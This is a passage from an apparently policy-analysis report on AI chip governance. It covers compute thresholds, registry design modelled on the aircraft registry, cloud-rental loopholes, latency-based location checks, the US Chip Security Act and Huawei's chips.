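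Nvidia's newer B200 performs roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Developers can do much of their training in the less precise 8-bit format, though they may not reach 40% of the chip's top speed.

| 10,000 chips at 40% use | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 29 days | 289 days |
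| B200, 16-bit | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | 13 days | 129 days |
| B200, 8-bit | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 6 days | 64 days |

A register that is 99% complete therefore misses too many chips to enforce a limit of 10²⁵ operations, and is of little use for 10²⁶. It would work better for 10²⁷, which would take 10,000 B200s three and a half years to reach in 16-bit format. Shavit accepts the general point that unmonitored chips set the size of the smallest run that inspectors can reliably detect.

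The calculation assumes that one developer gets all the missing chips. If 500 laboratories had 20 each, none could come near the thresholds alone. But training across distant machines has become more practical, so scattered chips are less reassuring than they were a few years ago.

A 1% gap may also be optimistic. Feith (2026) told a US Senate committee in June that "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology appeared to have reached China, judging by recent news of smuggling and loopholes.

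### Why aircraft lenders register willingly

The closest precedent for a private operator is the international registry of claims on aircraft, which, like AI chips, are expensive, have serial numbers and cross borders. The 2001 Cape Town Convention and its aircraft protocol let a bank or leasing company record its claim on an aircraft or engine above a certain size. Aviareto, a company in Dublin, has run the registry since 2006. It is a joint venture between the Irish government and SITA, which provides technology to airlines.

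The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, supervises Aviareto. ICAO appoints the operator for a fixed term, sets the rules and fees, and owns the data under the treaty. Aviareto generally has to compensate anyone who loses money because of its errors, and it must carry insurance for this.

Lenders have their own reason to register. If one bank lends $50 million against a jet and forgets to record its claim, a second bank can lend against the same jet, record its claim and get paid first. Airlines benefit too, because lenders charge less interest when they feel safe.

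Most chip owners would get no comparable benefit. They would tell a registry how many chips they had, and might then be inspected. Owners who borrow against their chips are the exception. CoreWeave, a cloud company, raised $2.3 billion in 2023 with Nvidia chips as security, and its lenders would presumably want to know that nobody else had a claim on the same chips. The Cape Town Convention already has separate protocols for railway equipment, space equipment and heavy machinery, so governments could add one for chips.

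Such a protocol might be worth having, but it would be a poor way to find smugglers. A company that pays cash would have no need to register. Lenders may also have less reason to use it, because American lenders can already record claims in state registers and chips lose value much faster than aircraft. Aviareto doesn't track where aircraft are. Aviation authorities and airports do that, and an airline can hardly avoid them. A smuggled chip can escape such checks more easily because it needs only electricity, cooling and a network connection.

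Nvidia could supply some of the missing pressure to register by refusing new chips, repairs or software updates to owners who don't. But it has less reason to be strict than the browser makers that police web certificates, because it has already been paid by the time one of its chips turns up in the wrong country. It would probably act against a good customer only if a law required it to.

### Trade secrets and security

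Even honest owners have reasons to object to a complete list, which would show rivals how fast a developer was expanding and when its next data centre would open. Thieves and hostile armies could also use it to locate the chips.

Bernabei and colleagues ask who would do the checks, why anyone should trust them, and how they would protect what they learned. They cite Apple's 2016 refusal to help the FBI unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone, and expect some companies to resist government access to their chips for similar reasons.

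Technical checks also create a security risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that manufacturers would sell the same chips at home and abroad, so an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking feature could use it to locate or disable chips in American military systems.

An exemption for small owners would remove many of the privacy problems. LCFI's principles include excluding small-scale computing, and a university with 16 chips can't train a frontier model. For large owners, the operator could publish national totals and keep individual entries confidential. Inspectors would see only the entries for the chips they had picked.

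Keeping the register secret would make mistakes harder to catch, because only a few officials and employees could see it. An outside auditor would have to check it for errors, as any reader can do with a public list like the DNS root.

### Renting what you can't buy

Even a perfect registry of chip owners would leave out the people who rent the chips. A developer in Shanghai can train a model on chips that a Malaysian company owns and keeps in Malaysia. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act, which one of them said was meant to stop China from "simply renting" what it can't buy. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspicious customers.

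The government then went further by itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the export controls. It took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the main terms:

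- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China and certain other countries.
- "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several linked ones.
- Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to get a licence.
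- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence as well, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Either set of chips would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year in 16-bit format at 40% use. A Chinese customer who stayed just under the limit at one site would need slightly over a year to reach the EU's threshold.

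A customer could rent 300 B200s from each of five unconnected companies without exceeding the limit at any of them, and the companies might not know about each other's rentals. A shared register of large rentals could reveal the pattern, which is an argument for having one. But rentals can last as little as an hour, and customer lists are among a cloud company's most sensitive secrets. It would be more realistic to record only rentals above some size that last for weeks, and to let a government compare them.

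### Location checks and the American bill

Several proposals would have the chips help confirm their own location. A server in a known place sends a message, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal had to travel there and back.

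Timing a chip's reply to a server in Frankfurt can show that the chip is still nearby and hasn't moved to Beijing. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy. The check also can't identify the chip's owner or the customer using it. Shavit warns that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features, although an inspector would probably see the damage afterwards.

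The Chip Security Act would turn checks like these into law. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to American Compass, a think tank. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Huizenga (2026) proposed adding a June version of the act to the annual defence bill. That version comes close to creating a government register. It would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user, and to make anyone in the supply chain provide the information.

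But the record is optional, and Rehman thinks it should be compulsory because inspectors could later use it to verify a treaty. Rehman also objects to the deadline for the first location checks, which is now a year, up from 180 days in the original bill.

Huizenga's text also imposes no requirements on chips inside the United States. This makes sense for export control but would be a serious gap in an international agreement, because other governments would be unlikely to accept a register that listed their chips but not America's.

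The text leaves some room for private organisations. The owner or another reliable company could vouch for the chips, and a contractor could run the servers that measure the delays, but the government would still choose the methods and punish violations.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach the bill and two other export bills to the defence package. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report on 8 December that the House text included all three bills and that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

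### Chinese chips

No American law or Western non-profit can make Huawei report the chips it makes in China. How much this matters depends on how powerful those chips are. FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, quotes former US official Chris McGuire as saying that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

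If he is right about the factor of five, matching 10,000 of America's best chips would take 50,000 of Huawei's, which is expensive but affordable for a large country. Strict controls on American chips also give Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei, so a register used only to deny those companies chips could end up covering a smaller share of the world's computing power.

A complete register therefore needs China's agreement. Shavit suggests that governments could find new factories by tracking sales of chipmaking machines, and place monitors in each factory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds surprise audits, in which inspectors would compare the register with factory logs, customs papers and the purchases of large cloud companies. Both proposals depend on governments letting foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings.

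Governments have agreed to something similar before, but slowly. Bernabei and colleagues point out that seven years passed between the first American plan for international control of nuclear material and the speech that started serious talks. Negotiating the nuclear agency's statute took another three years, and the statute came into force a year later.

### The verdict for chips

A private operator could keep the records, but it couldn't make the register work without states behind it.

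| Task | Private operator | State or treaty body |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which chips count | Gives technical advice | Decides, and revises the definition |
| Recording chips and transfers | Does the work | Makes reporting compulsory and punishes lies |
| Protecting and publishing data | Stores entries and publishes totals | Decides who may see the rest |
| Remote location checks | Runs the servers | Approves the method |
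| Inspections | Supplies trained staff | Provides the right to enter |
| Large rentals | Receives reports in a standard format | Compares customers and issues licences |
| Missing chips | Reports them | Investigates, seizes chips and refuses exports |

A separate private body would add little if the registry served only American export controls, because the Commerce Department needs the information for its own use and can hire a contractor to run the database. An independent operator becomes more attractive when several governments must rely on the same list and none wants another to run it. The aircraft arrangement would then be a sensible model. A company in a smaller country would run the registry for a fixed term, under a supervisor that owns the data. It would also have the backups and reserve funds that any registry needs.

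The supervisor should pay the operator a set budget, because fees for each chip would make it depend on a handful of cloud companies.

The division of work would matter most when something went wrong. If 400 B200s at a data centre in Malaysia stopped responding to location checks, the registry operator would ask the owner for an explanation, and the owner might blame a cooling failure. After a week, the operator would mark the chips as unconfirmed and send the same notice to every government in the agreement. Malaysian officials could then enter the building, and the Commerce Department could hold up the owner's next shipment. If the chips were in a repair room, the operator would correct the entries and the owner would have lost a few days. If they were gone, 400 chips at 40% use could reach 10²⁵ operations in a little under eleven months, so investigators would have some time, provided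 that no other chips were missing.
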